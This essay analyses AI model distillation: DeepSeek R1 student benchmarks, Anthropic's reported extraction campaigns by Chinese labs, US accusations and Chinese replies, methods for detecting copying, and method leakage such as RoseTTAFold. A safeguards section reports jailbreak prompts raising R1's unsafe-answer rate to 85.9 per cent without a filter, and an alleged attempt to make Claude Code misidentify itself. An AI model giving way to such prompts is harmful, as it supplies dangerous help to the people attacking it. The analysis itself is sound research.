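The clearest measurements are in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes the Chinese company DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. DeepSeek fine-tuned open models of several sizes on 800,000 samples generated with R1. The table shows the percentage of problems that the students based on Alibaba's Qwen models solved at the first attempt. It also shows the scores of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained by reinforcement learning alone. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems many times and training strengthens whatever led to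 correct answers.

| Model | AIME 2024 (school mathematics contest) | MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Student, 32 billion parameters | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Student, 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
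| Student, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| 32 billion, reinforcement learning without a teacher | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

The two 32-billion-parameter models provide the closest comparison here between a world with the leader's outputs and one without them. The student beat the model trained without a teacher on all four tests, by more than 25 points on AIME. DeepSeek said that training the model without a teacher took enormous computing power. It did not train its students further with reinforcement learning, though it expected that doing so would improve them substantially.

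DeepSeek owned R1, so it could train its student models on R1's full reasoning. Several leading companies now hide their models' reasoning from customers or show only a summary. *The Distillation Game* (2026) tested what outsiders can still gain from such models, using GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview as teachers and a Llama model with 3 billion parameters as the student. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the student's score rose from 0.76 per cent to between 52 and 55 per cent, depending on the teacher. Training on questions and answers alone raised it only to 3.4 per cent. The starting score below 1 per cent suggests that part of the gain came from learning to set out a solution at all. On the harder MATH problems the teachers added little, and the student scored 12 to 16 per cent with a teacher, against 11 per cent from questions and answers alone.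 The student learned less from summaries of the reasoning than from the full reasoning, but summaries still helped.

A rival can use the leader's outputs without training anything. In *Artifact Distillation*, Ozdayi and Wadhwa (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 solve practice problems and write down its procedures. A smaller model could then look these up while it worked. This raised the pooled score of Qwen3.5-27B, a model from a different company, from 0.730 to 0.800 over four kinds of task. In *D-Skill*, Yuan, Li and Gonzalez (2026) compared a strong and a weak model's attempts at the same tasks and turned the differences into written lessons for the weak one. The lessons closed 75 to 95 per cent of the gap between the two models on spreadsheet work, simulated household tasks and chess puzzles. These tests are narrow, but a rival can produce such documents without waiting for a training run.

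DeepSeek also showed that a developer can do without a teacher if its base model is large enough. It trained R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, from a 671-billion-parameter base model using only reinforcement learning. R1-Zero's score on AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, close to R1's. DeepSeek's early attempts to do the same with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters brought no meaningful improvement. So a teacher's outputs probably matter most to developers that cannot afford a very large model.

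DeepSeek reports that the web pages used to train R1-Zero's base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that the base model may have learned from them indirectly. A leader's outputs can thus reach rivals that never open an account with it, because users publish them. To test whether reasoning could develop without such exposure, DeepSeek also applied reinforcement learning to a small mathematics model that predated OpenAI's first reasoning model. The resulting model scored 22.3 per cent on AIME, against 7.9 per cent for the ordinary version.

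### Savings in computing power and in months

The Epoch AI essay *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether developers with a tenth of the leaders' computing power can compete with them. It estimates that distillation might reduce the computing power a developer needs several-fold, but describes the evidence as weak.

The R1 students would imply a larger saving. Judged by MATH, distillation saved several orders of magnitude of computing power in pre-training, the first and most general stage of training, but judged by GPQA it saved only several-fold. Epoch AI found such a large difference suspicious and looked for broader evidence. Ai2's Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size while using a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only part of its training, so this is an upper bound on what distillation saved. OpenAI's "mini" models may have several times fewer parameters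 than the models they learned from, yet human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 per cent of the time. The Olmo comparison measures data and the OpenAI comparison measures parameters, and neither converts easily into computing power.

Training on a leader's outputs requires a modest amount of text. Epoch AI puts DeepSeek's 800,000 samples at about 4 billion tokens. Lambert estimates that the Claude conversations Anthropic attributes to two Chinese companies came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens, enough to meaningfully improve a model's later training. By comparison, one of the datasets used to fine-tune Olmo 3 had 20 billion tokens.

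How much earlier a rival finishes because of a saving in computing power depends on which part of the work needs less of it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rival would spend six months on pre-training and six more teaching the model to reason and use tools. If the leader's outputs cut the computing power needed for the second stage to a third, and the rival has a fixed supply of chips, that stage takes two months and the rival arrives four months earlier. In general, cutting the computing power a stage needs by a factor of *f* shortens a stage of *m* months by *m*(1 − 1/*f*) months. The saving in this example can't exceed six months, because the rival still has to do the pre-training. A real rival might also use the saved computing power to build a better model instead of an earlier one.

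Epoch AI concludes that distillation probably makes a tenfold gap in computing power several times smaller but does not close it. Distillation can reduce the computing power needed by much more when a developer wants only a narrow set of abilities. This complicates safety policy, because the thresholds described earlier also concern specific abilities.

### Small students, benchmarks and reinforcement learning

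In the table above, the smallest student keeps much of the teacher's ability in competition mathematics but less than half of the teacher's science score. It scores higher than GPT-4o on both mathematics tests but lower on science and programming. Epoch AI would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad range of abilities.

More or better data may not help a student that is too small. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) describes experiments in which the teacher was a system that called a language model between 3 and 85 times on each problem. The teacher improved almost every time it made more calls, but a student with 1.7 billion parameters showed no clear trend. That student stayed below the teacher even after changes to the data mix, longer training, and adjustments to more of its parameters,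 while a student with 4 billion parameters overtook the teacher. A larger student may not be the only remedy, since *Bridging Teacher-Student Capability Gaps with Recurrent Computation* proposes changing how a small student computes so that it can gain more from a strong teacher.

Benchmark scores can also overstate a distilled model's ability. Epoch AI warns that developers may optimise such models for particular benchmarks, and that the models then do worse on other tasks. OpenAI's mini models, for example, often do worse on tasks that depend on recalling a lot of knowledge. Lambert also reports that researchers have seen many cases in which a teacher was a bad match for the student, and training on its outputs unexpectedly made the student worse.

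The hardest limit on training on the leader's outputs comes from reinforcement learning, which the best models now need on a large scale. DeepSeek's method had the model attempt each question sixteen times and scored each attempt against the group's average. If all sixteen answers are wrong, they get the same mark for accuracy and the model learns nothing from it. A model with a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem gets at least one correct answer in only about 15 per cent of such groups. If the leader's examples first raise that chance to 20 per cent, the figure is 97 per cent. So copied reasoning can save a great deal of computing power at the start. After that, the model has to learn from its own attempts, since another model's attempts contain little information about its mistakes. Lambert notes that generating these attempts takes most of the computing power used in reinforcement learning,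 and a rival can't collect them from the leader.

### The dispute over distillation through an interface

In 2026 US officials and companies accused Chinese developers of distilling American models, and commentators disagreed about how much this could explain.

In July, a White House adviser accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of distilling American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, to build its Kimi K3. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied sarcastically that the company must have trained a new frontier model in fifteen days, since Fable 5 went public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). The timing does make it very unlikely that K3's basic abilities came from Fable 5. But Moonshot could still have used Fable 5 for a late round of fine-tuning, or used earlier Claude models, which had been on sale for much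 longer. Anthropic had also first launched Fable 5 on 9 June, though it had to withdraw the model a few days later.

Lambert is right that the 2015 method is impossible through an interface, but a model can still learn something useful from a teacher's outputs, as the experiments with GPT, Claude and Gemini as teachers show. Lambert's statement is sometimes taken to deny this. Epoch AI's essay says that the R1 students saw the teacher's full probabilities, but according to DeepSeek they learned from generated samples, which a customer can collect if the interface shows the reasoning.

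Lambert thinks distillation is useful but secondary. He describes it as a way to buy computing power. A company that has money but can't get enough chips can pay for an American model's answers instead of generating its own data, without a large up-front commitment. He doesn't think distillation is crucial to the Chinese companies' later-stage training. He also doubts that its effect on how far they trail the models they learn from would be easy to measure.

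Others treat distillation as central. Dmitri Alperovitch, chairman of the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, told Just Security that theft by distillation explained part of the rapid progress of Chinese models. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) single it out among the ways Chinese developers draw on American ones because its influence is plausibly significant and it is relatively easy to fix. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, which proposes a defence, says that anyone with access to a frontier model's interface can replicate a substantial fraction of its capability far more cheaply than the original developer built it.

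The case that distillation played a central role rests heavily on how quickly the gap closed. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report from a US policy group that treats distillation as a major channel, puts Chinese models about 26 points behind US models on a combined benchmark index in September 2023 and about 3 points behind in January 2025. But SCSP concedes that such data cannot separate the Chinese companies' own progress from gains due to distillation. A several-fold saving also makes it hard to believe that distillation made no difference. On present evidence, the middle position looks strongest for a company with good engineers and its own large models. For a smaller developer, or one that wants a single ability, distillation could account for most of the progress.

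Lambert credits the investor Kevin Xu with the argument that if Chinese companies rely on distillation to stay close to the leader, they may never learn the techniques they would need to overtake it. Cutting them off would then set them back at first but make them stronger later. On this argument, training on the leader's outputs would help rivals catch up sooner but delay any model that overtakes the leader.

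### How a student can outperform its teacher

A distilled model can be better than the original, for several reasons. A White House memorandum of April 2026 came close to denying this when it stated that models distilled without permission do not replicate the full performance of the original, even if they appear comparable on select benchmarks.

A student model can learn from several models at once. Hinton and colleagues trained ten speech-recognition models that differed only in their random starting points. One such model classified 58.9 per cent of the test segments correctly, and averaging the predictions of all ten gave 61.1 per cent. A single student trained on the averaged predictions reached 60.8 per cent, better than models of its size trained directly on the same data. A rival that collects answers from several companies' models might benefit in a similar way.

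A student model can also learn from a selection of the teacher's outputs. If the teacher solves a problem in three attempts out of ten, a developer that can check the answers will keep only those three, so the student trains on a higher share of correct answers than the teacher produces. Lambert recalls that Claude Sonnet was for a time ahead of the larger Claude Opus, and attributes much of this to good distillation from Opus inside Anthropic.

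The student can also be as large and as well trained as its teacher, or more so. *Self-Knowledge Distillation with Progressive Refinement of Targets* (2020) notes that a student with the same capacity as its teacher can match or beat it. A rival may have a larger base model than the one it copies, or do its own reinforcement learning after the copying. The teacher then provides a starting point, and how good the rival's model can become depends on the rival's own resources.

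*Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) reports that two Chinese models outperformed Claude Opus 4.6, the model they were allegedly distilled from, on a private test of cybersecurity skills. The developers can't have trained for the test because it was not public, so the result counters the suspicion that distilled models do well only on benchmarks. Lebovic also notes that newer American models were still ahead. The result does not show how much of the two models' skill came from Claude, because both companies also do extensive training of their own.

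### Whether safeguards carry over

Dangerous abilities can pass to a student model even if the leader blocks every dangerous answer. A rival that trains on the leader's harmless reasoning and code gains general skills that users can apply to harmful purposes. DeepSeek warned that R1's stronger reasoning makes its harmful answers more workable when someone bypasses its refusals.

Safeguards carry over to a student model much less reliably than capabilities do. A student could learn to refuse certain requests if its training data included refusals, but a developer that wants a capable model has little reason to include them, since refusals don't help the student learn mathematics or code. Other safeguards, such as output filters, identity checks and security for the leader's weights, are outside the model, so a student can't learn them from the leader's answers.

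DeepSeek's tests of R1 show how much a model's safety can depend on an external filter. R1 gave unsafe answers to 25.2 per cent of a set of risky questions without the company's filter and 8.5 per cent with it. When the testers added prompts designed to defeat the model's refusals, the figures were 85.9 and 4.3 per cent. R1 is an open-weight model, and anyone who downloads it gets it without the filter. DeepSeek also warned that users can remove the built-in protections by training the model further.

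A follower can build its own safeguards, as DeepSeek did for the version it runs itself. But it has to do that work separately, and distillation makes only the capability cheaper. In the worked example, the rival's model adds five times as much risk a month as the leader's, to reflect the possibility that its safeguards are weaker.

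## What is known about distillation of frontier models by rivals

Experiments show that one model can learn a great deal from another's outputs. It is harder to establish which rivals have trained their models this way, and on how much data, because the companies that allege copying hold most of the evidence. Outsiders rely on those companies' disclosures, government accusations, some Chinese research papers that describe the practice, and tests that compare models' behaviour.

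### What American companies reported

The accusations of distillation began with DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025. *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, from the America First Policy Institute, a US advocacy group, points out that most American companies had not yet publicly reproduced OpenAI's reasoning models when R1 came out, so people wondered how DeepSeek had managed it. OpenAI privately told US officials of its suspicions soon afterwards. On 12 February 2026 it sent the House of Representatives committee on China a memo that, according to the Taipei Times (2026), accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of American labs. A Reuters story in The News reported that OpenAI had linked some accounts to DeepSeek employees.

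Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed over 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese developers. An exchange is one request and Claude's response to it. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000.

According to Anthropic, all three companies wanted Claude's most distinctive abilities: reasoning through long tasks, using tools and writing code. Moonshot also collected material on computer vision and on operating a computer, and later tried to reconstruct Claude's hidden reasoning. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer. It also had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme, and those grades could be used to train another model by reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also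 asked for politically safe answers to questions about dissidents and party leaders.

The MiniMax case is the most direct evidence of how quickly a release can help a rival. Anthropic says it detected the distillation campaign before MiniMax had launched the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. If that account is right, the release began supplying a rival with training data within a day. MiniMax still had to train on the data and launch its model, so we cannot infer from this how many months it gained.

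Anthropic made a larger accusation in June. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had told US senators that the lab behind Alibaba's Qwen models used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges. The campaign reportedly ran from 22 April to 5 June, averaging about 640,000 exchanges a day. AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026), another Reuters story, quotes a letter in which Anthropic called it the largest known attack of its kind on the company.

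In a report on 10 September, Anthropic attributed 151 million queries to Alibaba, about five times the June figure, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude*. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reported that Anthropic had named seven Chinese labs, and noted that the disclosures do not measure how much distillation matters to China's AI sector. Anthropic also accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and the electronics company Xiaomi of mishandling their own users' data, which had ended up in requests to Claude, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026).

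### How much text the campaigns collected

Anthropic counted exchanges, but training data is usually measured in tokens. Lambert, in Interconnects, converted exchanges to tokens by assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. Moonshot and MiniMax's combined 16.4 million exchanges would then contain 164 to 410 billion tokens, which Lambert rounds to 150 to 400 billion. The table below applies his assumption to each company, including Alibaba's June figure, which he did not have when he wrote.

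| Company | Exchanges Anthropic reported | Tokens, at 10,000 to 25,000 per exchange |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 1.5 to 3.75 billion |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | 130 to 325 billion |
| Alibaba (April to June 2026) | 28.8 million | 288 to 720 billion |

By this estimate, Moonshot and MiniMax collected 8 to 20 times as much text as the 20-billion-token dataset used to fine-tune Olmo 3. Lambert thought making the Olmo dataset ten times larger would be quite reasonable, so the two companies could plausibly have used much of what they collected.

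The estimate may be too high, because an agent's exchanges overlap. If an agent finishes a task in 20 calls to Claude, each call adds 1,000 tokens, and the software resends the whole history each time, the calls contain 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 20,000 = 210,000 tokens. That is 10,500 per call on average, which is within Lambert's range, but only 20,000 of the tokens are distinct. If all 16.4 million exchanges were like this, the two companies would have collected about 16 billion distinct tokens, slightly less than the Olmo dataset. Lambert does not specify how much of each exchange he counts as new text, so the useful amount could be a tenth of his figure, which would still be a substantial training set.

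DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges made up less than 1 per cent of the February total, a share Lambert judged negligible. He suspected that a small team was responsible and that much of DeepSeek didn't know about its work. He thought the grading requests could have been used in a reinforcement learning run, but that this was very unlikely because the access was spread over so many accounts.

His judgement is sound for DeepSeek's main models, but less certain for a narrow use. Epoch AI estimates that the 800,000 samples used to train the small models distilled from R1 averaged about 5,000 tokens each. At that length, the Claude exchanges would total 0.75 billion tokens, nearly a fifth of the tokens in those samples and enough to teach a small model something specific. Token counts are also a poor measure of the effect of grading, since a grade takes only a few tokens but can still change what a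 model learns.

Lambert cautions that Anthropic can count only what it detects on its own service, and that the same companies may have collected far more elsewhere, including from other American models. But Lambert also notes that a large quantity of outputs does not guarantee a benefit, because working out how to use another model's outputs in a company's own training is itself a research problem.

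### Accusations by the US government

On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief science adviser, issued a memorandum on "adversarial distillation". According to PBS (2026), he accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to extract capabilities from American AI systems. A day earlier a House committee had advanced a bill, described in Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, that would require official assessments of such campaigns and a public list of those responsible, and would provide powers to impose sanctions on them.

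Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the Chinese campaigns worked by prompting a model. She noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all treated them as breaches of their terms of service, which is a contractual violation. Some coverage made the campaigns sound like a break-in, including the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), which was published the same week and described foreign entities cracking into American networks.

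*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory published by the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI on 8 September, is the most detailed official accusation. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. They described distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy and believed that the Chinese government probably knew about it. They also wrote that distillation had made the companies' development timelines much shorter, but did not say by how many months.

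The description of distillation as "core" is based on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but scale alone is weak evidence that distillation is core. A company can collect hundreds of billions of tokens for one stage of training and still do most of its work itself.

The agencies alleged that Moonshot used GPT-4o for Kimi K2 and a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 for Kimi K3. In July, a Moonshot employee had mocked the suggested link between Fable 5 and K3 because the two models launched so close together. The agencies also wrote that MiniMax improved its M2 model with outputs from Claude and Gemini. They argued that DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million was misleading because it left out the cost of the data DeepSeek had distilled.

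Some of these pairings do not fit the models' public release dates. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled twelve models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but their list includes Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in late September. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before most of the listed models existed. Later versions issued under the same names could have used some of them, but the original R1 could not. The errors may only be careless dating, but they are a reason to treat the other pairings with caution. The Moonshot list also includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI published for anyone to download.

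### Replies from China

China's government rejected the accusations. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning urged the US to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears" and credited China's progress to its own technological strength, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). The Ministry of Commerce said the accusations had no basis in fact or law, Caixin reported. A critique published by Fudan University in Shanghai argues that the memorandum turned a technical dispute into a policy campaign driven by American unease about Chinese progress, especially in open-source models.

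Chinese officials were less absolute in private, according to a US official who spoke to Reuters. At a meeting in Chengdu in July, they defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft, but they promised nothing concrete.

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press about the September advisory. DeepSeek's researchers had answered the earlier accusation about R1 in 2025, telling reviewers for the journal *Nature* that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models.

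### Distillation described in Chinese documents

Chinese researchers have also described the practice in their own publications. In November 2026, Reuters published a review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, which found that distillation had moved from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. The full investigation is available in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

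The cases are small in scale. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. Researchers at Alibaba, which makes Qwen, reported in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. In February 2026, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o's plans to train a small model to coordinate several AI agents.

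These papers are the easiest evidence to check because they are public and written by the people who did the work. But they show only that Chinese researchers train models on American outputs, not that companies built their flagship models this way. The o1 paper also warned that relying heavily on distillation could leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs.

Reuters found government documents encouraging distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for industry, but none instructing companies to distil American models. A US official said Washington considers distillation the main reason for the narrowing gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor among several, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

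### Interests of the accusers and claims that outsiders can check

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these accusations. Chinese models compete with Claude on price, and customers may hesitate to buy a model with a reputation as a copy. In June, when Anthropic was still a private company, Fortune (2026) reported that the Alibaba dispute might strengthen Anthropic's pitch to investors by presenting it as strategically important to the US. The accusations have also drawn attention to Anthropic's own record. Alongside the February accusations, Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic had agreed to pay 1.5 billion dollars to authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries.

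Anthropic also has a policy interest. It has long supported limits on selling advanced chips to China, and rapid Chinese progress looks like evidence that the limits do not work. In the February post, Anthropic answered that this progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models, and that large-scale extraction needs advanced chips. The US government, which imposes the limits, has the same reason to favour this explanation, while the accused companies and the Chinese government have obvious reasons to deny it.

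Anthropic's statement about Chinese progress is also hard to reconcile with the phrase "unavoidably posed" in its safety policy, because the statement implies that some of the risk from rivals was avoidable.

Anthropic's interest in these claims does not make them false, but outsiders can check only part of the evidence. Anthropic attributed the campaigns using IP addresses, request metadata and similar records, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own services. It also matched the Moonshot records to public profiles of senior staff and compared the timing of MiniMax's campaign with the company's published plans, but the records are not public. Anthropic wrote that it was publishing to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake, yet it released only its conclusions and one prompt approximating those it saw, so outsiders cannot verify its count of the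 exchanges.

SCSP's October report repeats the figures but labels them as allegations by Anthropic that have not been independently verified. Its headline total of 44.8 million exchanges is the February figure of 16 million plus Alibaba's 28.8 million. The separate figures for the four companies add up to 45.35 million. The difference doesn't matter, because the figures cover different periods and are all lower bounds, but SCSP's total is no more reliable than the two Anthropic disclosures it is based on.

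SCSP tracked the gap between American and Chinese models using benchmark scores that outsiders can reproduce. The gap shrank to about 3 points in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November. The US agencies say Chinese companies were distilling American models throughout this period. In a later comparison, Claude Fable 5 scored 163 and Kimi K3 scored 158, a gap of 5. If distillation were the main cause of the narrowing, one might expect steadier progress, though the gap could have been wider without it.

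The account evidence can establish that a company's staff collected Claude's answers, but not that the company trained a particular model on them or that the model improved. Establishing either of those requires examining the model.

### Testing whether one model learned from another

One way to test for copying is to look for traces of the teacher model in the student's behaviour, the simplest being a student that gives the wrong name for itself. In one widely shared test from December 2024, DeepSeek's V3 identified itself as ChatGPT in five of eight attempts. This suggests that V3 was exposed to ChatGPT's text, but it may have picked up the name from the web, which contains many conversations in which an assistant introduces itself as ChatGPT. In 2023, Google's Gemini identified itself to some Chinese-speaking users as a Baidu chatbot, and few people concluded that Google had distilled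 Baidu's model.

A model that gives its correct name may still have been distilled, since a developer can delete the teacher's name from the training data. The US agencies wrote that MiniMax had tried to convince Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, that it was a MiniMax product. If that worked, Claude Code's answers would have carried MiniMax's name without any editing.

Writing style is harder to disguise. In 2025 Copyleaks, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, trained three classifiers to recognise the style of Claude, Gemini, Llama and OpenAI's models, and attributed a text to a model only when all three agreed. It reported a precision of 99.88 per cent, meaning that nearly all its attributions were correct when tested on texts of known origin. It then found that 74.2 per cent of texts by DeepSeek's R1 matched OpenAI's style. But the precision figure covers only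 texts from the four model families used in training, which did not include DeepSeek's. The classifiers can show that R1 writes more like an OpenAI model than like the other three, but not why.

Shared mistakes seem to be stronger evidence, because there are many ways to be wrong. If two models both get a four-option question wrong and choose at random, they will pick the same wrong option a third of the time. Elliot Kim and colleagues reported in 2025 that, on one public leaderboard, models agreed 60 per cent of the time when both were wrong. They found strongly correlated errors even among large, accurate models from different companies. So agreement above a third is normal, and a test has to compare the suspected pair with pairs known to be unrelated.

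Suppose, for example, that a suspected student and teacher are both wrong on 1,000 questions and agree on 70 per cent of them, while unrelated pairs agree on 60 per cent on average. The standard error from chance variation is √(0.6 × 0.4/1,000), or about 1.5 percentage points, so the excess is more than six standard errors. But 70 per cent is still unremarkable if unrelated pairs range from 50 to 72 per cent, so the margin of error should be based on the variation among unrelated pairs rather than the number of questions.

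Ivica Nikolić, Teodora Baluta and Prateek Saxena built a test on this principle in 2025. Using ordinary access to two models, it checks whether their outputs are more alike than those of unrelated models. Over more than 600 models, it reached 90 to 95 per cent precision and found 80 to 90 per cent of the derived models. The tested models had 30 million to 4 billion parameters, far fewer than the ones in dispute. The derived models were also fine-tuned or otherwise adapted versions of an original, so they had inherited its trained parameters. A Chinese model that learned from Claude's answers would have its own parameters and resemble Claude much less.

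Precision also falls when true copies are rare. A test that finds 85 per cent of derived models with 92 per cent precision, in a sample where half of the pairs are related, wrongly flags about 7 per cent of unrelated pairs. If only one pair in ten is related, the same test will flag 8.5 related pairs and about 6.7 unrelated ones in every 100, so its precision drops to 56 per cent. An analyst who compares every Chinese model with every American one should expect many false alarms.

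The leader can make distillation easier to detect by watermarking its outputs. A watermark is a slight statistical bias in a model's choice of words, which readers can't see but which can be detected in a large amount of text. Tom Sander and colleagues at Meta showed in 2024 that a model trained on watermarked text picks up a trace of this bias. They could detect the training when only 5 per cent of the training text was watermarked, with a probability below 1 in 100,000 that chance would produce the result. Unrelated models can produce similar outputs, but this doesn't confuse the test, since no other company's model would acquire the same bias by coincidence.

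A rival's model could still acquire the bias from the web, which is the main confounder for all of these tests. Users publish the leader's answers online, as with the OpenAI text that reached DeepSeek's base model, so a rival can pick up the style, errors, name and even the watermark without running a distillation campaign. Strict filtering would reduce the effect, but nobody can remove all AI-written text. This accidental copying matters as much as a deliberate campaign to the question of whether release helps rivals advance, because both depend on the leader releasing its model. The distinction matters for accusations of misconduct, though, because only a deliberate campaign breaks the leader's terms.

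The two kinds of evidence are therefore strongest together. Anthropic knows which abilities MiniMax targeted before its model appeared, so a tester could check whether that model improved more at agentic coding than at skills MiniMax did not ask Claude about. Web data would probably not produce a difference that closely matched the requests. But MiniMax's own engineers presumably worked on the same skills, and their work would add to the same difference.

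## Copying the leader's methods

A rival can also copy how the leader built its model, without using any of the model's outputs. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, defines this kind of knowledge as the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. It covers model design, training methods and ways to make a model run quickly. About every eight months from 2012 to 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance.

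A copied method is useful for longer than copied outputs. A student model trained on Claude's answers gains some of the abilities Claude had at the time, but a better training method improves every model the rival builds afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of training on human feedback, the technique that made language models easy to talk to. A company that had obtained this technique before publication would not have gained a usable model from it, but with the necessary chips, data and engineers, it could have improved every model it went on to train.

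### How methods reach other developers

The most obvious way to copy a leader's methods is to read what it publishes. OpenAI's 2020 paper on its language model GPT-3 gave the model's size, design and training settings. Leading companies have since become more secretive, and OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out all three. Companies still publish system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models, but these deal mainly with tests and safeguards.

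Releasing a model's weights discloses more than a paper does. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can see exactly how its developer designed it, and can continue training it instead of starting from nothing. This can save more time than distillation. If a rival needed six months for pre-training and six for later training, distillation could shorten only the later training, while a good enough open-weight model could replace the pre-training.

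Methods also spread when people change jobs. Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI, several of them on GPT-3. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reported that in July Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer design behind today's language models, left Google for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure model AlphaFold, left Google for Anthropic. Axios described the leading companies as a tightly connected ecosystem that hires from the same small pool.

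Employees also share methods with people at other firms without changing jobs. Von Hippel (1988), in *The Sources of Innovation*, observed that engineers often cannot find the specialised know-how they need in publications, and that the people most likely to have it are engineers at competing firms. Many of the best AI methods are short, which makes them easy to share this way. Experts at RAND's workshop thought that an idea as important as the transformer's attention mechanism could leak through a conversation at a party.

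Finally, outsiders can infer part of a model's design from its outputs, speed and benchmark results, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. Any user could see that OpenAI's first reasoning model worked through a problem before answering, but a subtle improvement in training may not be visible from outside.

Only some of these routes depend on a release. A leader decides whether to publish a paper or weights, and it exposes its product's behaviour when it gives customers access. Engineers change jobs and talk to friends whether or not their employer launches anything. If a rival would have learned a method from a new employee anyway, that method doesn't count towards how far the release advanced the rival, even though the rival took it from the leader.

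### Reconstructing AlphaFold 2 from a conference talk

The clearest case of reconstruction from partial information comes from biology. Every two years, research groups compete in CASP, a blind test of predicting proteins' three-dimensional structures from their chemical sequences. At CASP14, in late 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 far outperformed every other entry. DeepMind outlined its approach in a 30-minute talk but did not publish the method.

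Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021), in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*, list five ideas that they took from the presentation:

1. AlphaFold 2 started from the raw sequences of related proteins instead of statistics computed from them.
2. It used attention, which handles links between distant parts of a protein better than the older technique of convolution.
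3. It processed the sequence and a map of distances within the protein on two parallel tracks, passing information back and forth.
4. A further network then refined the positions of the atoms directly.
5. DeepMind trained the whole system together, working back from errors in the final structure to the input.

The talk didn't cover the exact architecture, loss functions or training techniques, so Baek and colleagues, based mainly at the University of Washington, tried many ways of connecting the parts. Their first success was a two-track network that did considerably better than their own earlier software. They then added a third track, their own idea, for the positions of atoms in space. The resulting system, RoseTTAFold, beat every CASP14 method except AlphaFold 2.

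*Science* published the work on 15 July 2021, about seven months after the talk and the same day *Nature* published DeepMind's full paper. An automated service had been testing RoseTTAFold on new proteins since 15 May, so the team had a working system within about five and a half months of the talk.

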